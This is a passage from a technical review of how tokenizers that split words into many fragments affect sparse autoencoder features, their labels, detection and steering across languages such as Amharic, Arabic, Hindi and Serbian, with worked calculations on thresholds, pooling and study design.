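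They also shuffled the words in each sentence. In languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the similarity to the original often stayed above 0.7. This suggests that the features depend little on word order, but it doesn't show whether they respond to meaning or spelling, since a shuffled sentence still contains the same words.

The main limitation is how the features were selected. The comparison includes features that a few languages share, but it would have excluded a "train" feature that fires equally often in every language. Dictionaries may contain many features that fire equally across languages, alongside the ones tied to a script.

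Heavy splitting might even give a language more features. In *Reading The Dictionary*, an informal write-up, Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues trained dictionaries on a one-layer model that used GPT-2's tokenizer. Their data was mostly English, with some French, Arabic, Japanese and Yoruba. They note that Japanese and Arabic take more tokens for the same amount of text, which biases the features they found towards those languages. This fits the earlier calculation for a fixed amount of text, in which a language's share of the training positions grows with its fertility. However, they don't measure the bias or say how many of the additional features mark meanings. One apparently did, since an automated tool labeled it as Japanese legal terminology. They report nothing about Yoruba, the only low-resource language in the mix.

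### When a fragment is a morpheme

Some fragment features are informative because their fragments are morphemes. A feature for a plural or case ending can show that the model tracks grammar. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) give the best examples in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They searched about two million features, from dictionaries for all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and found 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages. GPT-4.1 then described each of these features from the 40 examples that activated it most strongly.

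The Bulgarian features in the first two layers included some for single Cyrillic letters and some for common suffixes that mark gender and number. Features in layers 3 to 9 covered a wider range of stems, prefixes and suffixes. Descriptions of features in later layers dealt more with how these parts form clauses and grammatical constructions. Turkish, which builds words from long chains of suffixes, also had features for roots and suffixes in early layers. Hindi had features in early layers for vowel signs that mark inflection.

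In Hindi, Llama's tokenizer separates many vowel signs from the consonant before them because of its letters-only rule. This breaks up words, but the final vowel sign often has a grammatical role. For example, only that sign distinguishes लड़का ("boy") from लड़के ("boys") and लड़की ("girl"). A feature for such a sign could therefore reflect the tokenizer's rule, Hindi grammar, or both.

Context can help distinguish a feature for a letter from one for a morpheme. The Georgian dative *sakhls* begins and ends with the letter ს (*s*), but only the final ს marks the case. A feature that fires on both is a letter feature. If it fires only on the final ს, here and in other dative nouns, it is a dative feature. Such a feature would be a finding about how the model processes Georgian, even though it fires on a single byte.

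The method Andrylie and colleagues used was likely to find features of this kind whatever else the dictionaries contained. To qualify, a feature had to fire on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its text examples, and no other language could reach half that rate. Features for common letters, suffixes and function words could meet these criteria, but a feature for "train" would fire too rarely, so the study doesn't show how many Bulgarian concepts have features.

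The 10% threshold would exclude more word-level features in a heavily split language. A feature that fires once per word, on the last fragment, covers 77% of tokens at a fertility of 1.3 but only 12.5% at a fertility of 8. Above a fertility of 10 it would fall below the threshold, while a feature for a frequent byte would still pass. The same search on Amharic split into bytes would therefore find mostly fragment features, even if the dictionary also had good features for whole words.

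The descriptions are also less precise than they sound. GPT-4.1 described one Hindi feature as relating to Pakistan, but the feature fires on more than a tenth of Hindi tokens, so it must respond to much else. Andrylie and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions mainly fit the examples where a feature fires most strongly. A language model using the descriptions to predict where features would fire was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also found a Japanese-specific feature that fires more strongly on certain Bulgarian morphemes than on Japanese text.

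That overlap may come from the dictionaries' training data. Andrylie and colleagues report that all the documents were in English, German, French, Spanish or Italian, with English at 74%. The data can have contained little Bulgarian, so the dictionaries may have learned some of their "Bulgarian" features from other text, and those features happen to fire on Bulgarian too. Researchers who use public dictionaries to study a low-resource language will often have the same problem.

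How far the morpheme argument applies depends on where the tokenizer cuts. Most of the cuts that Arimbur and colleagues examined in Hindi and Marathi words missed the morpheme boundaries, so many fragments aren't whole morphemes. In Amharic, even single bytes can carry information about vowels. Unicode lists the forms of each consonant in a fixed order and in groups of eight, so the last three bits of a character's third byte nearly always indicate its vowel. The letters ር (*r*), ም (*m*) and ፍ (*f*) have the third bytes AD, 9D and 8D, which all end in the bits 101, indicating a consonant with no full vowel.

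Vowel information matters in Amharic because the language expresses much of its grammar by changing the vowels between consonants. Eight of the possible third bytes end in the bits 101. A feature that fires on only one of these bytes is a byte feature, but one that fires on all eight when they are the third byte of a character would mean that the model has recovered part of the vowel system from bytes.

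## Detecting a known concept in fragmented text

If a model uses the same direction for "train" in English and Amharic, a dictionary can learn the feature from English text alone. The feature must then fire on ባቡር, the Amharic word, even if the tokenizer splits it into nine bytes and the model combines them poorly. Researchers also have to find that one firing in a sentence that may be 200 tokens long.

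### Features that languages share

The most direct evidence for shared features concerns grammar. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained dictionaries on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23 8B, a model designed for 23 languages. The dictionaries' training text was mostly English. For each of the 23 languages, the researchers used labeled sentences to train a simple classifier for each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense. They then estimated which dictionary features most influenced each classifier.

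The 32 most influential features for a property overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every influential feature that at least two languages share, the Llama 3 classifiers' average performance fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small number of features accounted for most of the drop.

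The 23 languages include Hindi, Persian and Vietnamese but not Amharic, and none is clearly low-resource. Grammar is also an easy case because number and tense come up in almost every sentence, unlike a concept such as "train". The classifiers used the sum of a sentence's activation vectors, so the results don't show whether a feature fired at the end of a word, on an earlier fragment or elsewhere.

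The dictionaries also described some languages better than others. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama 3's activation vectors with a dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 93% of its ability to predict text in English and French, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese.

Languages share features for more than grammar. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B and compared the features active at the last token of each. The features for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The similarity peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, where features common to nine or more of their 15 languages occur mostly in the early to middle layers.

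This may be a problem for heavily split words. A model that assembles words slowly may not have finished assembling ባቡር by the layers where its features are most widely shared across languages, and in later layers the features may be more specific to each language. No one has checked how much the layers where words are fully assembled overlap with the layers where features are most shared for a language like Amharic.

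### When a shared feature fires

Suppose a "train" feature scores 5.0 at the end of a word that the model has fully assembled, and its JumpReLU threshold is 2.0. If the last byte of ባቡር holds only 30% of the "train" component, the score is

$$0.3 \times 5.0 = 1.5$$

and the dictionary records zero. The model has some information about the train, but the feature gives no sign of it. The word would need to retain at least 40% of the component for the feature to fire.

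In practice, the score may fall faster than the component does because the encoder also adds a fixed offset. If the component contributes 7.0 and the offset is −2.0, the complete word scores 5.0, but a fragment with 30% of the component scores only 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1. The feature fires only if at least about 57% of the component is present.

Karne measured how far above their thresholds real features fire. In one middle layer of Gemma 3 27B, the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop in its score would turn it off. About 12% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, and a drop of roughly 9% would turn them off. These figures cover all the features active at the end of a sentence, and features for single words may have wider or narrower margins.

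The dictionary applies the threshold at each position separately. If the model spreads "train" over three positions that each score 1.5, the total is 4.5, more than twice the threshold, but the dictionary outputs three zeros. Adding up the activations afterwards can't recover the signal. A researcher could instead read the scores before the threshold is applied, but those scores include the noise that the threshold is meant to remove.

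TopK dictionaries, which Qian and Scherrer used for Qwen and Llama, keep the k highest-scoring features at each position instead of applying a fixed threshold, so whether a feature with a score of 1.5 is kept depends on how the other features score there. At the end of a split word, features for the last byte, the last letter and the prefix may take up places that the word's own feature would otherwise fill.

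Some evidence suggests that shared features fire more weakly outside English. Song and colleagues examined 28 features from a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B on solutions to 40 math problems in English and Korean. Three fired only in English, on the words *of*, *the* and *to*. The other 25 fired in both languages, but typically less strongly in Korean. One of these, which marks that something is required, peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean, or 44% of its English peak. A detector with its threshold set at half the English peak would never have registered this feature in these Korean solutions.

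Splitting is unlikely to be the whole reason. A feature for rates peaked at 69.7 in English, where its top tokens were *per* and the slash, and at 21.8 in Korean, where its top token was the slash. A slash on its own isn't a fragment of a longer word in either language. (The English peak may have come from *per*, in which case the comparison is less telling.)

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) made a broader comparison in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*. They took English phrases that strongly activated features in Gemma 2 2B, machine-translated them into nine languages and measured the same features again. Average activations in Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi were 26% lower than in the high-resource languages at layer 6, where the gap was widest, and 20% lower at layer 25.

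Poor translations could produce part of that gap, as the researchers acknowledge, and averaging could produce more of it. If the study averaged over token positions, as it did when comparing activation vectors, a translation with identical firings but 1.36 times as many tokens would show a 26% drop. Malayalam and Hindi translations could easily have that many more tokens than the English text. The result therefore can't distinguish features that fire weakly from features that fire at full strength on a smaller share of tokens.

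### From token scores to a sentence score

A dictionary scores every token, but a monitor usually has to classify a whole sentence or document. Combining the token scores (pooling) is harder when a language uses more tokens for the same content.

The simplest method takes the maximum and treats the concept as present if the feature fires anywhere. Suppose the feature fires by mistake at a share $p$ of tokens. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a sentence of $n$ tokens is

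$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a feature fires falsely on 0.1% of tokens, the chance of at least one false firing is about 3% in a 30-token sentence and 18% in a 200-token one. The longer sentence is therefore about six times as likely to produce a false detection, even if both sentences mean the same thing and the feature is equally accurate on each token. Averaging activations over the sentence instead makes the concept easier to miss in longer sentences. A single correct firing of 10 averages to 0.33 over 30 tokens and 0.05 over 200, so a cutoff of 0.1 would detect the concept only in the shorter sentence.

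| Method | Score from one firing of 10, 30 tokens | Same, 200 tokens | Chance of any false firing, 30 tokens | Same, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 3% | 18% |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 3% | 18% |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.05 | 3% | 18% |
| Last token only | 0, unless the feature fires there | 0, unless the feature fires there | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Checking for a concept only at the last token keeps false alarms low regardless of text length. But that token is often a full stop, and a "train" feature that fired mid-sentence may no longer be active there. The method therefore works only for concepts that the model still represents at the last token.

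To hold false alarms at 3% in the 200-token sentence, the per-token rate would have to fall to about 0.015%. A researcher could raise the threshold to achieve this, but a higher threshold misses more partly assembled words, which are likely to be more common in the same heavily split languages. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which isn't true in practice. If a feature misfires on a particular byte, the mistakes will cluster in texts that use that byte, and the false-alarm rate will differ from one text to another.

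Karne tried three of these methods when comparing feature sets. Taking the maximum pushed the similarity scores to nearly 1, and averaging made them vary erratically between layers. Only the last token cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones, so Karne used it throughout. That choice suits comparing whole sentences, but it gives little evidence of how well a feature detects a word in the middle of one.

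Detecting toxic text is the best-studied practical case. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added up each feature's activations over all tokens in a text, marked the feature as on if the total exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on the result. This did about as well as more elaborate methods. In a test on English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, classifiers trained in the same language scored best, while those trained on English did moderately worse in the other languages. Training on Russian lets a classifier learn to ignore features that misfire in Russian, which training on English does not. All five languages are well-resourced, so the loss could be larger in low-resource languages.

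*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, runs a similar test on 13 languages, including Amharic and Tatar. It selects up to ten features that fire on many more toxic texts than clean ones, then flags a new text if any of them fires at any token. In English, this rule achieved an F1 above 0.90 without further training. The features selected for different languages overlapped most in the middle layers, and much less for distant languages than for European ones. Features selected in English transferred well to many other languages, especially in the larger of the two models.

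That rule takes a maximum over tokens and features, so false alarms can add up quickly. If each of ten features fired by mistake on 0.1% of tokens, the rule would flag 26% of clean 30-token texts and 86% of clean 200-token texts. Selecting features on English text screens out those that misfire in English, but not those that misfire only in Amharic, for which Qwen3's tokenizer uses about four times as many tokens.

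F1 can hide this problem. Half of the test texts in *Qwen-Scope* are toxic, so a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.67. A moderate score in a language that the tokenizer splits heavily could therefore come from a feature that recognizes some toxic text or from one that fires on nearly everything. The false-alarm rate on clean text would distinguish the two cases.

### Whether labels hold in other languages

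Researchers usually choose a feature by its label, a short description of what the feature responds to. A dictionary has too many features to inspect by hand, so a language model reads the passages where each one fires most strongly and writes the label. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, offers labels for Google's Gemma dictionaries.

Karne tested whether these labels hold in Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one script into the other without losing anything, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in their characters. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and kept those with labels about content, such as "political leaders" or "musical instruments". A miss means that the feature failed to fire at the last token of another version of the sentence. These are the miss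 rates at four of the model's layers:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text. They still responded to the content, since they missed unrelated sentences 77–96% of the time. Labels from a second language model gave almost the same ratios between the scripts, and two smaller Gemma 3 models showed the same ordering of languages.

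The fourfold gap probably overstates the problem. Karne chose the features because they fired on English and Russian versions of the same sentences, which gives both languages an advantage over Serbian. The comparison between the Serbian scripts doesn't have this flaw. When a feature fails to fire, another may fire in its place, as happens in absorption, so a miss doesn't prove that the model lost the concept.

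Some misses reflect a bad label. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences the feature missed. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about negotiating with prisoners, but not on the Cyrillic version. The Cyrillic result arguably fits the label better than the other three do.

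The experiment offers only a little evidence about splitting. Serbian takes 2.26 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 1.98 in Latin, compared with 1.24 for English. Across the 300 sentences, the difference in token count between the scripts accounted for about 3% of the variation in how many features the two versions shared, which counts against tokenization as the main cause here. However, Karne ran this check on whole sets of features, not on the misses, and both scripts take far fewer tokens per word than the seven or more that some tokenizers need for Amharic.

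### Labeling features from broken characters

When a feature fires on heavily split text, its examples may be hard to read. Text software can't display an incomplete UTF-8 character, so it normally shows a replacement symbol, often a question mark in a black diamond. If a tokenizer splits ባቡር into bytes and a feature viewer converts each token to text separately, the word appears as nine identical symbols. An Amharic reader can't tell that the word means "train" or distinguish it from any other word of the same length.

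A language model that writes labels from the same examples has the same problem. The replacement symbol is an ordinary character, and the original byte can't be recovered from it. A plausible label would be "corrupted text" or "non-Latin characters", even for a feature that fires only on trains. An analysis that keeps only labels about content would then throw the feature out. Karne's filter discarded a third of the labels, mostly because they described spelling, formatting or particular tokens. (It made little difference to the results there, but none of the languages was heavily split.)

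The viewer can avoid most of this by joining the bytes before it displays the passage. That leaves the choice of what to highlight. If the feature fires on the last byte of ር, highlighting the whole letter makes a word feature look like a letter feature, and highlighting the whole word makes a byte feature look like a word feature. Labelers need to see the readable word and exactly where in it the feature fires, along with other words that end in the same byte.

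For a shared feature, broken characters may never reach the labeler, because the examples are the feature's strongest firings. A feature that peaks at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean will have English examples at the top of its list even if the text contains plenty of Korean. The label will then be readable and correct for English but won't describe how the feature behaves in other languages. Drawing examples from several languages, as Karne suggests, would help. How often either problem spoils a label in a language like Amharic is unknown.

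### Adding English features to other languages

A feature that fires too weakly to detect a concept might still be useful for changing what a model does. In August 2026, Song and colleagues tested this with steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activation vectors while the model generates text. They began with math problems that a model solved in English but not in another language, such as Korean. They recorded the strongest feature at each token, then kept the features recorded at least once in the correct English solutions but never in the failed Korean ones. They dropped the most common half of these, which tend to reflect general writing habits, and the rarest tenth.

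While Gemma 2 9B solved problems in Korean, the researchers added the remaining features at every token it generated, in proportion to how much more active each feature had been in English. The model improved on a set of 311 competition problems. Its English accuracy was 56.9%.

| Language | Before | With selected features | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 48.2% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
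| Korean | 49.2% | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| Vietnamese | 48.2% | 51.8% | 52.3% |

The gain in Thai amounts to three more problems solved. In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones, so the benefit may have little to do with reasoning. Korean gives the clearest support. Suppressing the features selected for Korean also cut the model's English accuracy to 50.2%, compared with 55.1% when random features were suppressed.

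Swahili is the most relevant of the languages tested, although it uses the Latin script. On easier school problems, steering raised Gemma's accuracy in Swahili from 75.6% to 79.2%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B improved from 15.2% to 19.6%, compared with 95.2% in English. Most of this gap between Swahili and English evidently has causes that these features don't address.

Steering doesn't depend on detection, because it adds the direction whether or not the feature fired. The gains suggest that some English directions still work in other languages even where the features respond weakly, but they don't show that the same features would be reliable monitors. Song and colleagues also didn't measure how finely the tokenizer split each language. Their method adds features to the model's answer but leaves the problem text unchanged, so it may act too late to help if the model misreads a split word in the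 question.

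## Separating tokenization from script and data scarcity

Tokenizers tend to split Amharic words into many pieces, but Amharic is also rare in training data and uses a script that few other languages share. If a dictionary has no working "train" feature for Amharic, any of the three could be the reason. The model may have seen too little Amharic to represent trains well, or it may process text in the Ge'ez script separately from other text. Comparing Amharic with English can't separate these explanations, because the two languages differ in all three ways.

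The three factors also influence one another. Scarcity leads to splitting, because BPE makes few merges for a rare language. Splitting then adds to the scarcity when every language gets the same number of tokens, because those tokens cover less text in a heavily split language. None of the relevant studies varied splitting alone, but some kept one or two of the factors nearly constant, which narrows down how much tokenization could be responsible for.

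### Five languages with one tokenizer

The most detailed evidence comes from *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, which Abir Harrasse, Florent Draye and two colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They trained small models from scratch, so they controlled both the data and the tokenizer. They trained the four main models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. All the models used the same tokenizer, trained on an equal number of tokens from each language.

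This balanced tokenizer still split Arabic more than English:

| Measure | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Match between token and morpheme boundaries (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Fragments with no meaning of their own | 89% | 58% |

For example, it cut *tafaqad* ("inspect") into the meaningless pieces *taf* and *qad*, while *reading* became *read* and *ing*. The researchers also checked single-language tokenizers and concluded that Arabic had received a fair share of the vocabulary. They attribute the splitting to the structure of Arabic words. The main causes are different in Amharic, which gets too few merges, and in Nepali, where the letters-only rule blocks merges. The splitting is also mild compared with Amharic, where OpenAI's tokenizers need seven or more tokens per word.

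To look inside the models, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, which are close relatives of the sparse autoencoder. An SAE rebuilds the activation vector at one layer. A transcoder instead reads the vector $h_\ell$ that enters the MLP at layer $\ell$ and predicts what the MLP will add. In the cross-layer version, features that read from one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

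$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \leq \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Here $z_\ell$ contains the feature activations, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell'$. Each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. A feature that matters in several layers can therefore appear once instead of once per layer, which makes it easier to trace how features affect one another. The researchers drew these effects as graphs, with a node for each feature at each token position and an edge for each direct effect. They then grouped features with similar functions by hand. The encoder still processes each position separately, so, like a standard SAE, it has difficulty with a meaning spread over several fragments.

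In the first layer, and to a lesser extent in the next two, most features responded to a single token. From the graphs for Arabic sentences, the researchers concluded that the layers up to layer 3 mostly reassembled words. When the tokenizer left a word whole, the first layer sometimes linked it to its equivalents in other languages.

Shared features became more common in the middle layers. The researchers measured how multilingual a feature $f$ is by its entropy:

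$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of the text samples activating the feature that are in language $l$. The score is 0 for a feature that fires in only one language and about 1.61 for one that fires equally in all five. The average rose from the early layers to the middle ones and fell again towards the output. It did the same in an extra model trained without English, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6. The layers that deal with Arabic fragments therefore come shortly before those with the most shared features.

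A high average doesn't prove that Arabic has its full share of these features. One that fired equally in the other four languages and never in Arabic would score 1.39, or 86% of the maximum. The graphs are better evidence, because they show similar middle-layer clusters for Arabic versions of several sentences, but they cover only a handful of examples. (The revised paper also reports that about 77% or more of each language's own features overlap with those of English. This is hard to interpret, because a feature counts as a language's own only if at least half of the samples that activate it are in that language. Two languages could share one only if each supplied exactly half.)

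### What splitting explains in Arabic

The models share a tokenizer, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the amount of Arabic data while words are split the same way. One prompt was a translation of "The opposite of 'men' is". To answer "women" instead of repeating "men", the model relies on a cluster of features about men and women. In Arabic, this cluster was missing from the model trained on 90% English data, where Arabic made up only 2.5%, but present in the model trained on 50% English data, where Arabic made up 12.5%. Since both models split the Arabic words identically, the difference must come from the data. Adding the missing cluster's directions to the activation vectors restored the correct answer.

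However, most of the other languages had the cluster even at 2.5%. Arabic apparently needed more data than they did, possibly because of how it is tokenized, its script or its distance from English.

The balanced model, in which each language supplies 20% of the data, provides better evidence that tokenization is at fault. It failed to complete "Football, cycling, baseball are all" only in Arabic. It succeeded in Chinese, which also has its own script, so a different script alone doesn't cause the failure. When the researchers strengthened a cluster that promotes the word "sports", the model gave the right answer in Arabic too. The model evidently had the features it needed, but they were too weak. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this weakness to the early layers having to rebuild words from tokens.

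Equal shares may still have left the model with less Arabic to learn from. If the shares were measured in tokens, a fifth of the 3.55 billion training tokens would contain about 464 million words in English but 360 million in Arabic. The difference in content is probably smaller than the difference in word count, because Arabic words often include an article or a pronoun that English writes separately. The failure also involves only one prompt.

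A second result relates splitting to the features across languages. The researchers measured edge strength as a dot product:

$$s = x \cdot w$$

where $x$ is a token's vector before the first layer and $w$ is the direction to which a cluster responds. Languages with more splitting had weaker edges, with a correlation of −0.82.

The paper reports this correlation without a sample size, and the study has only five languages. With one point per language, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.99 to 0.23, which includes zero. With one point per language on each of the two tasks, it would run from −0.96 to −0.39, but two points from the same language aren't independent.

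Another factor could also produce the whole correlation. Suppose that a language's overall difference from English, $z$, correlates at 0.9 with splitting and at −0.9 with edge strength. The correlation that remains after accounting for $z$ is

$$\frac{-0.82 - (0.9)(-0.9)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.9^2)(1 - 0.9^2)}} \approx -0.05$$

The 0.9s are invented, but five languages are too few to rule them out.

The bigger problem is the definition of edge strength. It uses each token's vector before any layer has processed it, when *taf* can't yet contain the meaning of *tafaqad*. The definition therefore nearly guarantees weak edges from fragments. These edges show that the early layers have more processing to do, but not whether that processing succeeds.

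Another of the group's results suggests that a model's ability to assemble words from fragments depends partly on training. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic or German, its early layers got better at assembling words in that language, even though the tokenizer stayed the same. Further training on Chinese had the opposite effect, for which they offer only a tentative explanation. If a model assembles Amharic words badly, the cause may therefore be too little Amharic training data as well as too many fragments.

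### Sixty-one languages at layer 28

A much broader comparison found almost no relationship with splitting. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* (2026) examines Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters that Cohere designed for more than 70 languages. Farseen Shaikh, an independent researcher taking part in Cohere's open-science program, and two teammates trained SAEs with 16,384 features at layer 28 of its 36 layers. They then ran about 1,000 sentences, translated into 61 languages, through the model and counted how many features were active at the average token:

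| Language | Script | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | Latin | 645 |
| Welsh | Latin | 398 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 218 |
| Polish | Latin | 215 |
| English | Latin | 143 |
| Nepali | Devanagari | 105 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 103 |
| Marathi | Devanagari | 101 |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | 90 |

If splitting increased the number of active features, the most heavily split languages should come first. The languages of India, which this tokenizer splits most, came last. Over all 61 languages, the Spearman correlation between splitting and active features, which compares rankings instead of raw values, was −0.16. If the languages counted as independent, the 95% interval would be roughly −0.40 to 0.10. (Hindi and Marathi are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger.)

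When the researchers count features per character, Gujarati rises from last place to the middle of the ranking, with about 74, compared with about 30 for most European languages and 223 for Irish. Dividing Gujarati's 90 features per token by its 74 per character implies that an average Gujarati token covers only 1.2 characters. In texts with the same number of characters, the dictionary's features would fire about 2.5 times as often for Gujarati as for a typical European language.

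Neither count is ideal, because tokens and characters both hold different amounts of meaning in different languages. Since the sentences are translations of one another, firings per sentence would be a fairer comparison:

$$\text{firings per sentence} = \text{features per token} \times \text{tokens per sentence}$$

A language with few active features per token can still have many per sentence if its tokenizer produces enough tokens.

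Splitting could plausibly raise or lower the number of features per token, though the researchers assumed it would raise it. A fragment that identifies only a letter may need few features, while an ambiguous one may activate features for several words it could belong to. A correlation near zero could mean that splitting has no effect at this layer, or that these effects cancel out.

Data scarcity doesn't explain the ranking well either. Yoruba is a low-resource language but has more active features per token than English. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali have almost the same number as each other, although far more text is available in Hindi than in Nepali. The three share a script that the tokenizer splits heavily, so here too the study can't separate the effect of script from that of splitting.

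### The correction for Irish

Irish also distorted the study's count of language-specific features. At first, the researchers assigned a feature to a language if at least 60% of the feature's firings occurred in that language. Irish accounted for 752 (80%) of the 941 features that qualified.

The 60% rule favours Irish because so many features fire on each Irish token. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of Irish and English tokens, and that a feature makes up the same share of all firings in each language. The feature has no preference for Irish, but the share of its firings that occur in Irish is still

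$$\frac{645}{645 + 143} \approx 82\%$$

so the rule would call it an Irish feature.

The researchers corrected this by giving each language an equal budget of firings. If $a_L$ is the number of times a feature fires in language $L$ and $A_L$ is the total number of firings of all features in that language, the corrected share is in effect

$$\frac{a_L / A_L}{\sum_K a_K / A_K}$$

where $K$ runs over all the languages. In the example this gives 50%. After the correction, 226 features remained language-specific, 93 of them Irish. Forty of the 61 languages had one such feature or none. About 76% of all the dictionary's features fired broadly across languages and scripts, although that share depends on where the researchers set their thresholds.

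The same bias could affect results in other studies for languages whose text is heavily split by the tokenizer. A text translated into such a language has more tokens, so every feature has more chances to fire. Without a correction, this alone could make a dictionary appear to have many features specific to Amharic.

### How both results can be true

The transcoder study and the Tiny Aya study measure different things at different depths. Suppose a tokenizer splits a word into four fragments and the model has fully combined them by layer 5 of 36. The fragments' initial vectors have weak edges to any feature for the word's meaning, because no single fragment contains that meaning. By layer 28, the vector at the last fragment contains the whole word and might have an ordinary number of active features. Splitting would then have a large effect on Harrasse and colleagues' measure and none on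 Cohere Labs' published feature counts.

The number of active features could look normal even if the model never assembles the word, because features for the last byte, the script or the expected next word could be active instead of features for the word itself. A weak correlation at layer 28 is therefore compatible with both successful and failed assembly.

Feature activity may reveal little about the quality of Tiny Aya's Thai output. The model sometimes writes fluent Thai about things it has made up, such as when it described the old capital Ayutthaya as an Indian television actress. In 30 generated texts, the activity of Thai features was almost unrelated to a separate quality score (Spearman 0.05, interval −0.31 to 0.41). The sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives no reason to treat a language's feature count as a sign of how well the model handles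 it.

SAEs at several depths of Tiny Aya would make the comparison more direct. If fragments cause the most trouble in early layers, the relationship between splitting and the number of active features should be stronger there than at layer 28. The researchers would also need to check whether a feature for the right concept fires at the end of the word, because counting features wouldn't show this.

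### Activation gaps in Gemma 2

Sin and colleagues grouped ten languages by resource level and found weaker activations in Gemma 2 2B for languages such as Hindi and Malayalam. Their grouping also partly separates the languages by script, since three of the five "medium-to-low resource" languages use Indic scripts and none of the high-resource languages does. The weaker activations could therefore come from Indic scripts, or from how the tokenizer splits text written in them, as easily as from scarce data.

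The group's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fit this reading better than one based on resources alone:

| Language | Group | Script | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | Medium-to-low | Latin | 42.3% |
| Catalan | Medium-to-low | Latin | 42.2% |
| Chinese | High | Chinese | 40.7% |
| Russian | High | Cyrillic | 40.2% |
| Hindi | Medium-to-low | Devanagari | 35.9% |
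| Marathi | Medium-to-low | Devanagari | 31.5% |

Indonesian and Catalan do slightly better than Chinese and Russian, and Hindi does much worse. Across languages, the activation gap with English correlated with accuracy on three benchmarks at −0.93 to −0.95. Script, splitting, data and the quality of the machine translations could all contribute to these strong correlations, and Sin and colleagues didn't measure splitting.

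The gap grows from 18% at the first layer to 26% at layer 6, falls to about 20% at layer 14, and rises again to 24% at layer 19. Slow word assembly could explain the early peak, but if it were the only cause, the gap should mostly close once the model has assembled the words. A lasting gap of about 20% is more consistent with a persistent weakness in the model, or with averaging over more tokens.

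Sin and colleagues also trained the model to raise its activations in other languages towards English levels. With the same tokenizer, Malayalam activations rose by almost 90% at the targeted layer. Accuracy in Malayalam rose by 1.4 points on a science test but fell by 4.0 on MMLU and by 2.4 on a commonsense test. All three scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so small changes mean little. Still, stronger activations didn't solve the underlying problem, whether that was how the tokenizer splits words or something else.

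*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, a 2025 workshop paper by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues on the same model, does attribute weak results in Arabic to fragmentation, as well as to sparse feature activation. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Moving the early-layer activation vectors towards a region that the languages share improved performance.

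That improvement shows that a change inside the model can partly make up for the weakness in Arabic. It doesn't identify the cause, because the same change might also help a language with scarce data. The evidence covers one language and one task and comes from the same researchers as the transcoder study, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support.

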